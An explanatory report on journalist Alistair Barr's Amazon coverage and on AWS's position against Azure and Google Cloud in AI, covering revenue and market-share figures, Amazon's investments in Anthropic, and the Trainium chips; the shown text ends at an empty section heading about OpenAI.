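# Alistair Barr's coverage of Amazon, AWS and Anthropic in the AI race

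## Who Alistair Barr is and what is known of his Amazon coverage

Alistair Barr is a technology journalist at Business Insider. He has worked on Amazon coverage, on and off, since at least 2013. He reported on its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), for Reuters, and later ran teams of reporters who covered the company for Bloomberg and then for Business Insider. AWS rents computing power, storage and software to other organisations.

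Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, people in the industry have debated Amazon's position in AI. Critics said AWS had fallen behind Microsoft and Google. Amazon's large investment in the AI developer Anthropic can look like its best asset or like dependence on another company. Amazon has also been trying to rebuild its voice assistant, Alexa, with generative AI.

This report was written without access to Barr's articles for Business Insider, so it cannot summarize what he has argued there about Amazon and AI, judge whether his predictions held up, or say whether he changed his mind. The remaining sources are his earlier reporting for Reuters, the public record of his jobs and prizes, and a good deal of work by other people that a reader could easily mistake for his.

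### Career

Barr, who is originally from Britain, began in financial journalism, working for Kiplinger's, Bloomberg in London and then, for several years, MarketWatch, according to Talking Biz News, a site that covers the business press. In 2007 he won a Gerald Loeb Award, an American prize for business journalism, for his coverage of short selling (betting that a share price will fall). He moved to Reuters to cover e-commerce and was a Loeb finalist in 2013 for scoops on Facebook's stock market flotation. After that he was a technology reporter at USA Today and wrote about Google for The Wall Street Journal.

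In February 2016 he returned to Bloomberg, where he led the Big Tech team and managed the reporters who covered Apple, Amazon and Google. An editor can choose the stories, shape the reporting and rewrite the top of an article, but the byline normally still goes to the reporter. So some of Barr's influence on how readers saw Amazon from 2016 onwards probably can't be seen from outside.

Business Insider, then called Insider, hired Barr from Bloomberg as deputy technology editor. Matt Turner, its editor in chief of business news, later promoted him to global technology editor in a staff memo that Talking Biz News published. An unsourced profile, me.sh's *Alistair Barr*, dates the promotion to March 2022, which would mean he arrived in May 2021.

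Barr still writes as well as edits. He and his colleague Lloyd Lee won second place for commentary among large newsrooms for "Robotaxi reality check", according to the San Francisco Press Club's *SFPC 2025 Journalism Awards Winners* (2025). The awards covered work published between July 2024 and June 2025, Laird reported in *B.A.R. wins SF Press Club awards*. The winning entry was about driverless taxis, so the prize is evidence of Barr's standing as a commentator but not of his view of Amazon's cloud.

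### The 2013 reporting on Amazon's cloud

One detailed article about AWS does carry Barr's name. *Amazon gets help to lure big business to the cloud* (Barr, 2013) is a Reuters analysis of Amazon's attempt to sell cloud computing to large corporations. The South African site BusinessTech ran the text without a byline as *Amazon looks to woo corporates to the cloud* (2013).

Amazon had rented out computing since 2006 and had done well with start-ups, which like to buy capacity as they need it. Barr wrote about corporations and government agencies, which were harder to attract. They spent more than $300 billion a year on data centres, by Bernstein Research's estimate, and wanted firmer guarantees, closer tracking of costs and special features for regulated industries. He argued that Amazon could not win them over alone. It was recruiting consultants and software firms to fill the gaps, and an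 AWS executive told him that the partner network had grown from fewer than 1,000 members in early 2012 to more than 4,000.

Reliability was his most concrete example. AWS guaranteed that its main computing service, EC2, would be down for no more than about 22 minutes a month, or roughly 0.05% of the time. Some large companies wanted no more than five minutes. To meet that demand, the consultancy Cap Gemini spread a client's systems over AWS data centres in different regions, so that if one region failed the others kept running. If two regions were each down for 22 minutes a month, and failed independently, both would be down at once for less than a second. In practice, failures are not fully independent, and switching between regions takes time. Cap Gemini then wrote its own contract with the client, promising more than Amazon did. Nine enterprises used AWS this way, including the bus company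 Greyhound.

Many of the people Barr quoted made their living from AWS's shortcomings, so they had some reason to dwell on them. Matt McIlwain of the venture firm Madrona complained that Amazon "serves up ingredients and asks users to get cooking". Barr disclosed that Madrona had invested in start-ups that did this work for customers, and that a long-time Amazon board member headed the firm. Kyle Hilgendorf of the research firm Gartner had less of a stake. He and his colleagues found that AWS met 71% of what enterprises needed to fully adopt public cloud computing. That figure supports the thesis, but makes the gap sound manageable.

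The article then described a drawback of the strategy. A partner that helps a company combine AWS with its existing systems also makes it easier for that company to bring in a competitor. RightScale, a long-time AWS partner, also helped customers run software on Microsoft's and Google's clouds. Its chief executive, Michael Crandell, said of enterprises, "They just don't want to only use AWS."

Barr was writing about service contracts and data-centre outages, and did not discuss generative AI. He did not predict that ten years later Amazon would again rely on an outside company, Anthropic, for something its customers wanted.

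Barr also wrote for Reuters about a contract to handle data for the CIA. Amazon had beaten IBM to the contract by March 2013, and IBM contested the award. Investment analysts he quoted attributed much of Amazon's stock market value to AWS, a view that also appears throughout his piece on corporate customers.

### How a cloud company earns money from AI

The business Barr described in 2013 mostly rented out general-purpose servers and storage. It now also sells AI products and services. The Decoder reported that Andy Jassy, who ran AWS then and is now Amazon's chief executive, divides these into three layers: computing power at the bottom, access to AI models in the middle, and finished applications on top.

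At the lowest level, AWS rents out chips. Training an AI model (the long computation that produces it) and running it for users both take large numbers of specialised processors. Nvidia makes the best-known ones, and Trainium is Amazon's own alternative. Customers use Trainium by renting a cloud server, called an "instance". Amazon (2026) presents this as a convenience, since customers get the benefits of new hardware without having to install anything. Amazon's profit is the rent minus what it spends on chips, buildings and electricity. Designing its own chip can lower its spending on chips, provided the chip works well enough for customers to want it.

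The middle layer is Bedrock, an AWS service through which customers use models from Amazon, Anthropic and other developers. A company can add AI to its software by sending requests to these models, without training a model or managing chips itself. It generally pays according to how much text the model processes and generates. Adam Selipsky, then the head of AWS, made this the core of his pitch to Colvin and Robison (2023) in the Fortune feature *Amazon’s big bet on Anthropic looks even more important*. He said companies should work out how to use generative AI and leave the underlying technology to someone else, as they had learned to do with ordinary servers.

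Claude, Anthropic's family of models, is among the most popular on Bedrock. Amazon said in April 2026 that more than 100,000 customers run it on AWS. The figure measures reach more than income, because a firm trying Claude on a small project counts the same as one that has built its main product on it.

LexisNexis, which sells software and online services to law firms, is a good example of a Bedrock customer. It used Anthropic's models and AWS to build Lexis+ AI, a service that drafts briefs and contracts and summarises court decisions. Its chief technology officer, Jeff Reihl, told Colvin and Robison that the company would pick whichever model solved a given problem best, considering performance, accuracy and price. A cloud company that offers many models benefits from customers like this, but could lose them if its catalogue lacks the best models.

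Amazon's own products are the top layer. Jassy's examples were the shopping assistant Rufus, a smarter Alexa and AI tools for advertisers. Revenue from these products is harder to trace. If Rufus helps a shopper find a kettle, Amazon earns money from the sale, but nobody can say with much confidence how many such sales it would have made anyway.

The layers overlap in practice, and Anthropic is the clearest case. It calls AWS its "primary training and cloud provider", which makes it a large customer in the bottom layer. It is also a supplier in the middle layer, where Amazon sells access to Claude. Amazon has put Trainium and a companion chip, Inferentia, at the center of its work with Anthropic, so a law firm's question to Claude can bring in money for model access while also using Amazon's chips. "Amazon's AI revenue" can therefore mean several different things, and two commentators who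 disagree about how Amazon is doing may be looking at different layers.

### Amazon coverage at Business Insider

There is good evidence that Barr worked on Business Insider's Amazon coverage, mainly as an editor. In the memo announcing his promotion, Turner praised "our coverage of Amazon, Meta, the gig economy companies, and more under his leadership". A manager's praise in a promotion notice is weak evidence that the coverage was good, but the memo does show that Barr was responsible for Amazon stories that other people reported.

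The San Francisco Press Club's awards for 2025 show how that division of labour can look from outside. Business Insider's Eugene Kim took third place among large-newsroom profiles for "Amazon's amazing turnaround", about how Jassy won over Wall Street and overhauled the company. His colleagues Hannah Beckler, Adam Rogers and others took second place for investigative reporting with "The True Cost of Data Centers", which covers a subject close to Amazon's business. Barr's name appears on neither entry. He may have worked on one or both as an editor, but the Press Club doesn't indicate that he did.

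A better-known judgement on AWS raises the same problem of authorship. In autumn 2023, Amazon announced that it would invest $1.25 billion in Anthropic, with the option of going up to $4 billion. Colvin and Robison opened their Fortune feature by quoting press reactions to the news. The New York Times said Amazon was "trying to keep pace" with its rivals, CNBC said it was "racing to catch" them, and Business Insider said AWS "doesn't look like the leader".

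Colvin and Robison named no author for any of these phrases. If the promotion date on me.sh is correct, Barr was already global technology editor when the Business Insider line appeared, and he could have written it, edited it or had nothing to do with it. The five quoted words also don't show whether the writer was giving an opinion or reporting an analyst's. It would be a mistake to attribute the phrase to Barr rather than to Business Insider.

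It also isn't necessarily the site's settled position. Judging by its title, Kim's prize-winning profile was about a company on the rise. Both accounts can be true, since a chief executive can please investors with a leaner company while its cloud division trails in AI, but a reader who knew only one would have a lopsided idea of Business Insider's coverage.

Talking Biz News, the Press Club and Fortune report no opinion from Barr on AWS's place in AI, the Anthropic investment or Alexa. His documented statements about Amazon are those he made at Reuters in 2013.

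The analysts in the Fortune feature were less interested in who was ahead that autumn than in who could afford to stay in the race. Brad Shimmin of the research firm Omdia thought AWS would win business if it could offer Anthropic's models at a third of the cost of hosting OpenAI's, but he did not claim that it could already do so. Daniel Newman, who runs the advisory firm Futurum, expected the expense of AI to leave very few companies in the field, and considered AWS, Microsoft and Google all "too big to fail".

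## Whether AWS fell behind Microsoft and Google

When Business Insider wrote in 2023 that AWS "doesn't look like the leader", AWS was still the largest cloud company in the world by a clear margin. The critics knew that but were worried about its future, because customers had started to choose a cloud partly for its AI, and Microsoft and Google seemed to have more AI to sell.

### The case against AWS in 2023

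Microsoft had backed OpenAI since 2019, reportedly with $13 billion (Pringle, 2023, *Amazon isn't launching a Google-style 'Code Red'*). That gave its cloud, Azure, a head start when ChatGPT made companies want to try generative AI. In December 2023 Colvin and Robison wrote that no model on AWS had shown the range or effectiveness of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, and attributed talk of AWS "falling behind" to that gap. Microsoft also had Office contracts with millions of companies, so it could add AI to the documents and spreadsheets their staff already used.

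AWS's growth was also slowing. Its sales were about $80 billion in 2022, according to Pringle, and about $90 billion a year by the end of 2023, according to the Bloomberg text in Slashdot's *Amazon's Cloud Business Looks Vulnerable in Wake of ChatGPT*. Those rounded figures imply growth of roughly 12%, down from about 40% in late 2021. AI doesn't explain all of the slowdown, since businesses generally cut back on infrastructure technology in 2022 and 2023 as interest rates rose.

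Analysts at the investment research firm Sanford C. Bernstein gave the harshest verdict. After AWS packed its Las Vegas conference in late 2023 with AI launches, they wrote, "This is what last place looks like." They were joking about how hard Amazon was visibly trying, and the line can't have been about sales. But the Bloomberg article that quoted it predicted that AWS would be fine in the short term because most companies still treated generative AI as an experiment.

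JB McGinnis, who helps companies use AWS at the consultancy Deloitte, warned, "If they're not competing, they might lose the cloud game, too." The idea is that a company picks a cloud for its AI models, then moves its data and ordinary software there as well.

In a post quoted in *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off* (Haranas, 2026), AWS's current chief executive, Matt Garman, argued instead that customers want AI to run close to their data and applications, most of which are already on AWS. If he is right, AWS can start late in AI and still get much of the work, whereas McGinnis's view implies that a weak range of AI products could lead existing customers to leave.

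### Selipsky's reply

Adam Selipsky, who ran AWS in 2023, answered critics by arguing that it was too early for the lead to matter much. He told CNBC in June that companies were only "three steps" into a 10-kilometre race. He was promoting a new $100 million programme to help businesses use generative AI, a sum that Pringle called a fraction of what AWS could have pledged. He repeated the race comparison to Fortune in December. Colvin and Robison noted that when they asked whether AWS was catching up, he did not explicitly deny it.

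Bedrock's range of models followed AWS's long-standing strategy for selling computing, which was to offer plenty of options and compete on cost. Selipsky said that AI would be very big in the cloud but had not changed the fundamentals of the business. AWS's market share had stayed between 31% and 33% for a decade, while Microsoft had 23% and Google 10%.

A company can use the race comparison to excuse its position for as long as it is behind. The comparison also ignores switching costs, since a start-up that has built its product on a rival's cloud may be expensive to win back. Still, Selipsky predicted that the standings in 2023 would not settle the outcome, and AWS's later growth has mostly supported him.

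### Shares, growth rates and dollars

Both sides could cite true figures because market share and growth rates measure different things. Market share is a company's portion of current spending, much of which comes from customers who signed up years ago. AWS's share in 2023 mostly reflected choices companies made before ChatGPT existed. A growth rate reflects newer choices sooner, but it favours smaller companies, because the same dollar increase is a larger percentage of a smaller base.

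In the third quarter of 2025, AWS revenue grew 20% to $33 billion and Google Cloud revenue grew 34% to $15.2 billion, according to Runtime's *Damn, it feels good to be a cloud provider* (2025). This means AWS had taken in about $27.5 billion a year earlier and Google Cloud about $11.3 billion, so AWS added about $5.5 billion and Google Cloud about $3.9 billion. Google Cloud would have had to grow by nearly 50% to add as much revenue as AWS did.

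AWS's larger size does not excuse its performance against Azure, though. Azure grew 40% in the same quarter. Outsiders could not convert that into dollars with much confidence at the time, because Microsoft did not publish Azure's quarterly revenue until October 2026, as Bishop (2026) reported in *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*. The new figures put Azure's revenue at about $22.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, up roughly $6.4 billion from a year earlier. That increase was larger than AWS's, even though Azure started from a smaller base.

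Microsoft also reports a total for "Microsoft Cloud", which was $63.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Microsoft's *FY27 Q1*. That is more than AWS's $46 billion, but it includes business subscriptions to Microsoft's office software, so Azure is the closer comparison to AWS.

### The SemiAnalysis forecast

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centres, warned of a "cloud crisis" at AWS in early 2023. In September 2025, its article *Amazon’s AI Resurgence* (Ontiveros, Patel and colleagues, 2025) said the crisis had been real but that investors were now exaggerating it. The article forecast that AWS's annual growth would pass 20% by the end of 2025.

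They attributed AWS's difficulties partly to technical problems. Large AI jobs run on many chips at once, so they depend heavily on the network between the chips. AWS used its own networking system, which was slower and less pleasant to use than the alternatives, including Nvidia's. AWS also had to adapt Nvidia's machines to this system, which delayed their arrival. These problems deterred start-ups and research groups that wanted to rent a ready-made cluster.

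They thought the lack of a very large AI customer had hurt AWS more. They attributed Azure's lead in AI entirely to OpenAI, whose cloud spending of more than $10 billion all went to Microsoft as of mid-2025. Amazon now had such a customer in Anthropic and was finishing three data-centre campuses for it.

AWS then reported 20% growth for the third quarter, which met the threshold but didn't clearly pass it. The third quarter of 2026 was the sixth in a row in which AWS's growth accelerated, according to *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese account of Amazon's call with investors. Growth in the fourth quarter of 2025 must therefore have been higher than in the third, so the forecast was right. In the second quarter of 2026, growth was 37%, compared with the roughly 31% analysts had expected, according to The Next Web's *Amazon jumps as AWS growth soothes fears over its AI spending*.

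The explanation is less well supported than the number. In September, Ontiveros and colleagues did not think the new campuses were earning meaningful revenue yet, and Amazon's Project Rainier data centre in Indiana, which is part of Anthropic's infrastructure, started operating only at the end of October. AWS's growth had already reached 20% before the campuses could have contributed much. The campuses may well account for more of the growth since then.

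### The 2026 results

The table gives the three clouds' results for the third quarter of 2026. The revenue and market shares come from *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026), which took the shares from Synergy Research Group, a firm that tracks business spending on cloud infrastructure. The dollars added are the increase in revenue from the third quarter of 2025.

| | AWS | Azure | Google Cloud |
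|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $46.0 billion | $33.2 billion | $30.7 billion |
| Growth over the year | 39% | 48% | 103% |
| Dollars added | $13.0 billion | $10.8 billion | $15.5 billion |
| Market share, 2025 | 29% | 20% | 13% |
| Market share, 2026 | 26% | 19% | 16% |

AWS grew 39%, its fastest growth in nearly five years. But the market grew 55%, so AWS's share fell from 29% to 26%. Azure grew faster than AWS but more slowly than the market, so Microsoft also lost share. Google and some much smaller companies gained share. AWS got about a fifth of the roughly $60 billion that the market added to its quarterly total.

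The decline has been going on for a while. ITPro's *Amazon, Microsoft and Google lead the cloud market* reports that AWS had 33% of the market in the third quarter of 2021 and Google had 10%. Microsoft's share is harder to follow over the same period because Synergy changed how it treats the company, according to a footnote in Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Growth Surge Continues in Q3*.

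Google also added more dollars than AWS in 2026, so Amazon can no longer attribute the difference in growth to Google's small base. But the two totals are not quite comparable, because Google's now includes sales of systems built on its own AI chips, called TPUs, which customers install in their own data centres. Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, called these sales "a meaningful contributor" to growth (Haranas, 2026, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*). If they made up more than $2.5 billion of Google's increase, AWS added more than the rest of Google Cloud did. Kurian said growth without the TPU sales was still "very, very strong".

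Synergy's numbers offer a rough check because they cover only cloud infrastructure. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* put the market at $107 billion in the third quarter of 2025, and Synergy put it at $168 billion a year later. Multiplying those totals by the market shares gives an increase of about $13 billion each for AWS and Google. The shares are rounded to whole percentages, so these estimates can't show which company grew more. But Google Cloud had been less than half the size of AWS a year earlier, so a similar increase is a very good result for Google.

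None of this directly shows whose AI customers prefer. Jassy said in the summer that AWS did not have enough computing capacity to serve its customers, and The Next Web reported that Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent company, could not fully meet demand either. When every supplier is short of capacity, each one's growth depends heavily on how fast it can open data centres.

The results don't fully support either McGinnis or Garman. AWS's sales growth sped up, whereas sales would probably have stalled if weak AI products had driven existing customers away. But AWS lost market share, which it should have been able to hold if customers' data pulled AI work to AWS as strongly as Garman suggests. This comparison is somewhat unfair to Garman, because much of the new demand comes from AI developers, which had little existing data on any cloud.

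The critics of 2023 were right that AWS was behind in AI, and by 2025 Azure was adding more revenue than AWS. But AWS was always first in sales, so "last place" was a poor description. Its growth has since recovered, though Google is still catching up.

### OpenAI's models on Bedrock

The gap that Colvin and Robison described in 2023 has closed. Amazon (2026) reports that by October 2026 AWS customers could use OpenAI's GPT-6 models through Bedrock, alongside Anthropic's Claude and models from SpaceXAI and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Amazon had also opened a public preview of an OpenAI-powered Bedrock service for building and running AI agents.

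That makes Selipsky's plan to offer many models look better than it did at the time. Barr reported that Jassy now expects six to eight frontier models of similar quality within two or three years, and thinks most companies will use several. But AWS could not get OpenAI's models until Microsoft loosened its hold on OpenAI, which Runtime described in October 2025 as "allowing OpenAI to see other people". AWS can now match Azure, which has sold those models from the start, but having them does not put AWS ahead.

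Amazon said that Fortune 500 companies were spending nearly seven times as much on Bedrock as a year earlier, and that the volume of text passing through it had grown nearly 17-fold. It gave no dollar figures, and seven-fold growth is easier from a small base.

### What the growth costs

Amazon expects its capital expenditure, or spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips, to reach about $220 billion in 2026. It had planned $200 billion in February and spent $128 billion in 2025 (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Most of the $220 billion is for AWS, but it also covers robots and satellites. Alphabet expects to spend $200 billion in 2026 and $300 billion in 2027 (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). Microsoft's forecast for 2026 was about $175 billion (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft’s cloud growth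 accelerates, and so too does the spending*).

Amazon's operations no longer bring in enough cash to pay for this. In the 12 months to September 2026, they generated $168.3 billion, while Amazon spent about $210.7 billion on property and equipment. Free cash flow, the difference between the two, was negative $42.4 billion, down from positive $14.8 billion a year earlier. Cash from operations rose by $37.6 billion over the year, but spending rose by $94.8 billion.

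In the same results, Amazon reported its highest operating margin ever, and AWS's quarterly operating income rose from $11.4 billion to $17.8 billion. The profit and cash figures can both be right, because Amazon spends cash on a new data centre immediately but deducts the cost from profit gradually, over the years it expects to use it. Whether the profits last depends on how long the chips stay useful and whether customers keep renting them.

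Investors' reactions to Amazon's results have varied. Its shares rose more than 12% after the second-quarter results, when free cash flow over the previous 12 months was already negative by $7.6 billion. They fell 7% in after-hours trading in October, partly because of a cautious sales forecast for the holiday season, although AWS's growth had sped up again. Alphabet's free cash flow was also negative, by $9.1 billion, and its shares fell too. Microsoft said in July that it expected its free cash flow to stay positive through its 2027 financial year.

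Jassy's defence is that AWS will become far larger. He expects it to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, and to become a trillion-dollar business within five to ten years. To reach that size from today's rate of $184 billion a year, AWS would need to grow about 40% a year for five years or about 18% a year for ten. The lower figure is less than half its current growth rate.

He can point to signed contracts. AWS's backlog, the work that customers have committed to buy but AWS has not yet delivered, was $578 billion in October 2026, according to 鲍, up from $200 billion a year earlier. AWS will collect that money only if its customers can pay, and some of the biggest buyers of computing power are AI developers such as Anthropic, whose own income must keep growing quickly for them to honour their contracts.

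## Whether the Anthropic deal and Trainium are a strength or a dependence

Barr has no documented opinion on the Anthropic deal or Amazon's chips. The nearest parallel in his work is RightScale, an AWS partner that also helped customers use rival clouds. Anthropic is a much bigger partner, and it also does business with Microsoft and Google.

### What Amazon and Anthropic agreed

Amazon invested $1.25 billion in Anthropic in September 2023 and $2.75 billion in March 2024, and Anthropic made AWS its main cloud provider. In November 2024, Amazon invested another $4 billion and announced that Anthropic would make AWS its main training partner and use Trainium and Inferentia for its future models. AWS customers also got a head start in adapting new Claude models to their own data.

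The April 2026 agreement was much larger. Amazon invested $5 billion immediately and agreed to add up to $20 billion more, subject to what it called "certain commercial milestones". Anthropic committed to spending more than $100 billion on AWS over ten years and secured up to 5 gigawatts of computing capacity, measured by the electricity it draws. A large nuclear reactor produces about one gigawatt. Anthropic badly needed the capacity. It said its annualised revenue had passed $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025, and admitted that rapid growth had made Claude less reliable at busy times.

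Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic by October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). The rounds up to April total $13 billion, so Amazon had presumably paid $5 billion of the extra $20 billion by October.

The milestones are secret. Anthropic published its financing contracts in October, when it applied to list its shares on Nasdaq, but blacked out many terms. These included the units of capacity behind Amazon's payments, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. Amazon's remaining payments therefore seem to depend on how much computing capacity changes hands.

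### How the money moves

Ars Technica's *Anthropic gets $5B investment from Amazon* (2026) described Anthropic as using Amazon's money to buy Amazon's chips. Strictly speaking, Anthropic rents them. The money moves like this:

1. Amazon pays Anthropic cash and receives a stake in the company.
2. Anthropic combines that cash with its sales revenue and money from other investors, and uses some of it to rent computing from AWS.
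3. AWS records the rent as revenue as it delivers the computing.
4. Anthropic trains and runs Claude on the rented chips, and AWS customers pay to use Claude through Bedrock.
5. If Anthropic's business grows, its shares become more valuable and Amazon records a gain on its stake.

Suppose Amazon invests $5 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic spends all of it on AWS. Amazon gets its cash back, minus the cost of providing the computing. It also owns $5 billion of Anthropic shares and reports $5 billion of cloud revenue. AWS did real work for that revenue, but the revenue doesn't show that anyone other than Amazon was willing to pay for the work.

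The $18 billion Amazon has invested in Anthropic so far equals only about 16% of the minimum Anthropic has committed to spend on AWS, which is now $110 billion. If Amazon invests the remaining $15 billion, the share will rise to 30%. The true share is lower, because Amazon invested $8 billion of the $18 billion before the current contract existed. Anthropic's customers and other investors have to supply the rest. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). That is nearly as much as Amazon has invested in three years, so the circular flow of money from Amazon to Anthropic and back matters less than it did in 2024.

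Other suppliers also finance Anthropic, though. Broadcom, a chip company, has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes instead of cash for chip rent. The notes normally carry 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt instead of paying as it accrues. Arrangements like this leave Anthropic with more cash to spend elsewhere, including at AWS.

Amazon has made a large paper profit on its investment in Anthropic. It valued its stake at $190.4 billion in June 2026 (Bishop, 2026, *Who's getting Anthropic's compute spending?*), more than ten times what it had invested. Such gains can make Amazon's profits hard to interpret. Its operating income rose from $17.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $28.1 billion in the same quarter of 2026, but its net income fell slightly. Amazon said this was mainly because a $9.5 billion gain on Anthropic had raised the 2025 figure.

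### How much AWS relies on Anthropic's spending

Anthropic must spend at least $110.0 billion on AWS between May 2026 and April 2036, or pay the difference. It can cancel only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the problem. These terms come from an amended version of Anthropic's prospectus, which the newsletter writer Sean (2026) analysed in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*.

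Spread evenly over ten years, the minimum is $11 billion a year. That is about 8% of AWS's annualized sales of $132 billion in late 2025, and about 6% of the $184 billion rate it has reached since.

Anthropic may already be spending well above the minimum. Its entire computing and infrastructure bill was $9.86 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which would have been 21% of AWS's revenue if all of it had gone to AWS. The real share must be lower, because Anthropic also pays Google, SpaceX and others. Neither estimate includes what AWS's other customers pay to use Claude on Bedrock. Anthropic's share of AWS's growth could be larger than its share of revenue, since its computing bill rose by about 77% in one quarter.

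AWS's reliance on Anthropic looks heavier when measured against its backlog. Sean calculated that Anthropic's minimum spend equals about 19% of the $578 billion that customers have committed to spend at AWS. That share is much higher than 6% partly because the backlog counts all ten years of Anthropic's contract at once.

Anthropic can probably pay its computing bills for now. It owes $69.8 billion under all its computing and infrastructure commitments in the 12 months from September 2026, slightly more than its annualised third-quarter revenue, and it had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments. But it made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second, as it spent $5 billion on short-term computing. Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers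 can leave at any time, while its own commitments are fixed.

If many of them did leave, Anthropic might struggle to pay its AWS bill, Amazon's stake in Anthropic would lose value, and Trainium's most important user would need fewer chips. A contract that Anthropic can't cancel protects Amazon if Anthropic prefers another supplier, but much less if Anthropic runs out of money.

### What Anthropic does for Trainium

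Amazon's chip design division, Annapurna Labs, has to decide what a chip should do long before customers can use it, so a chip that suits today's models may be a poor fit for models two years from now. Anthropic helps by passing on what it learns from training Claude. Amazon says the two companies' engineering teams talk almost daily, about everything from small optimisations to the overall design of future chips.

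Anthropic also uses Trainium on a scale that few companies could match. By April 2026 it was training and running Claude on more than a million Trainium2 chips. Project Rainier, the cluster that Amazon built for it, launched with nearly half a million. A cluster links its chips so that they can work on the same job, which tests the network and software as well as the chips. Claude is the best evidence Amazon can offer other customers that Trainium can train a leading AI model.

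The chips also make Amazon less reliant on Nvidia. In April, Amazon said Bedrock did most of its inference, the work of running trained models for users, on Trainium. Amazon can therefore move a lot of work off Nvidia chips without asking Bedrock customers to change their software.

Jassy argues that Trainium is also cheaper. On the October earnings call, Amazon said its in-house chips had saved customers more than $2 billion in the third quarter, Barr reported. This is Amazon's own estimate, and it includes Graviton, the company's general-purpose processor. Amazon also said revenue commitments for the two chips had grown more than 20-fold in a year. Anthropic's ten-year contract covers both, so it probably accounts for much of the increase.

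Independent analysts have become more positive too. In December 2024, SemiAnalysis thought Amazon was on its way to having competitive chips. A year later it nicknamed Trainium3 the "Amazon Basics TPU", after Amazon's budget household brand and Google's chip. Its latest assessment, Xie, Ahmad and Chu's *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (2026), credits Amazon with "impressive momentum". That same week, The Information's *Amazon Chases Google’s TPU Momentum With a Fast Inference Chip* called AWS "a laggard" in both chips and models, which is compatible with Amazon improving quickly.

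### Why other customers find Trainium harder to use

Nvidia's main advantage over Trainium is software. Programmers have spent years writing AI software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and code tuned for one company's chips won't necessarily run well on another's. A company that moves to Trainium may have to rewrite the routines that do the heaviest calculations, then check that the model still works as it should.

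Anthropic needed dozens of engineers to get its models working on more than a million Trainium chips, according to Le Fil IA's *Amazon prépare, selon Bloomberg, la vente de ses puces Trainium* (2026). The article is an AI-written summary of other outlets' reporting, so the number should be treated with some caution. If it is roughly right, most companies could not afford to do the same. Amazon has used AI coding agents to build two tools that should make it easier to move to Trainium. If such agents become good at translating code between chips, CUDA will protect Nvidia less than it has.

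Amazon says more than 100,000 customers use Trainium. As with the count of Claude customers, the number doesn't show how much each customer uses the product. A better test will come in late 2027, when Amazon plans to start selling Trainium for use outside its own cloud. TechSpot's *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers* (2026) reports that Jassy described this as a multibillion-dollar business. He has also calculated that Amazon's chips would bring in about $50 billion a year if Amazon sold them as a chipmaker would. But that total includes sales to AWS itself, so it is weak evidence of outside demand.

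Google's existing TPU sales give it a lead of a year or more over Amazon. Amazon is also trying to catch up on speed. On December 1 it announced Trainium3SR, a version of its Trainium chip designed to run models faster (Dotson, 2026, *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference*).

### Anthropic's other suppliers

By October, Anthropic had promised to spend more with Google than with AWS, its main cloud provider. The table shows Anthropic's minimum commitments to the three big cloud providers, with Sean's yearly averages.

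| | Minimum spending | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7 billion |

Anthropic also plans to use more of Google's TPUs between 2028 and 2031, at an estimated cost of $125 billion to $150 billion. It has agreed to rent up to $120.5 billion of computing on Nvidia chips from SpaceX through 2029, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. These are commitments, not payments, so AWS could still be receiving more than Google today. But they make it hard to argue that Amazon will be the main beneficiary of Anthropic's future growth.

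Anthropic spent years building software that assigns jobs to Trainium, Google, Nvidia or AMD chips, so that it can move work between them. It is also leasing data-centre capacity directly from other partners, a programme it calls Anthropic Direct, and expects to pay $125.2 billion in rent over five years. Anthropic explained in its prospectus that it wants alternatives because Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which supply its computing, also compete with it. They could "prioritize their own compute needs" when capacity is short, and could also learn about its business from the computing it buys.

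Amazon's large stake gives it little power to prevent any of this. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) reports the stakes the two companies would hold in Anthropic after the planned share sale. Rijo reported in October that Amazon had capped its stake at 12%, so the two Amazon figures probably use different definitions. Amazon can't vote on most matters. Anthropic set up a class of shares without ordinary voting rights, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes their holders as "primarily strategic business partners". Amazon can influence Anthropic through prices, contracts and the capacity it offers, but it can't outvote the founders to move Anthropic's work to Trainium.

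Anthropic also depends on its cloud partners. Cloud marketplaces, where customers buy Claude through a cloud company, brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. That figure covers all cloud companies, so AWS's share is smaller. Still, falling out with AWS would be expensive for Anthropic, because AWS both runs its models and helps sell them.

### OpenAI as a second large customer

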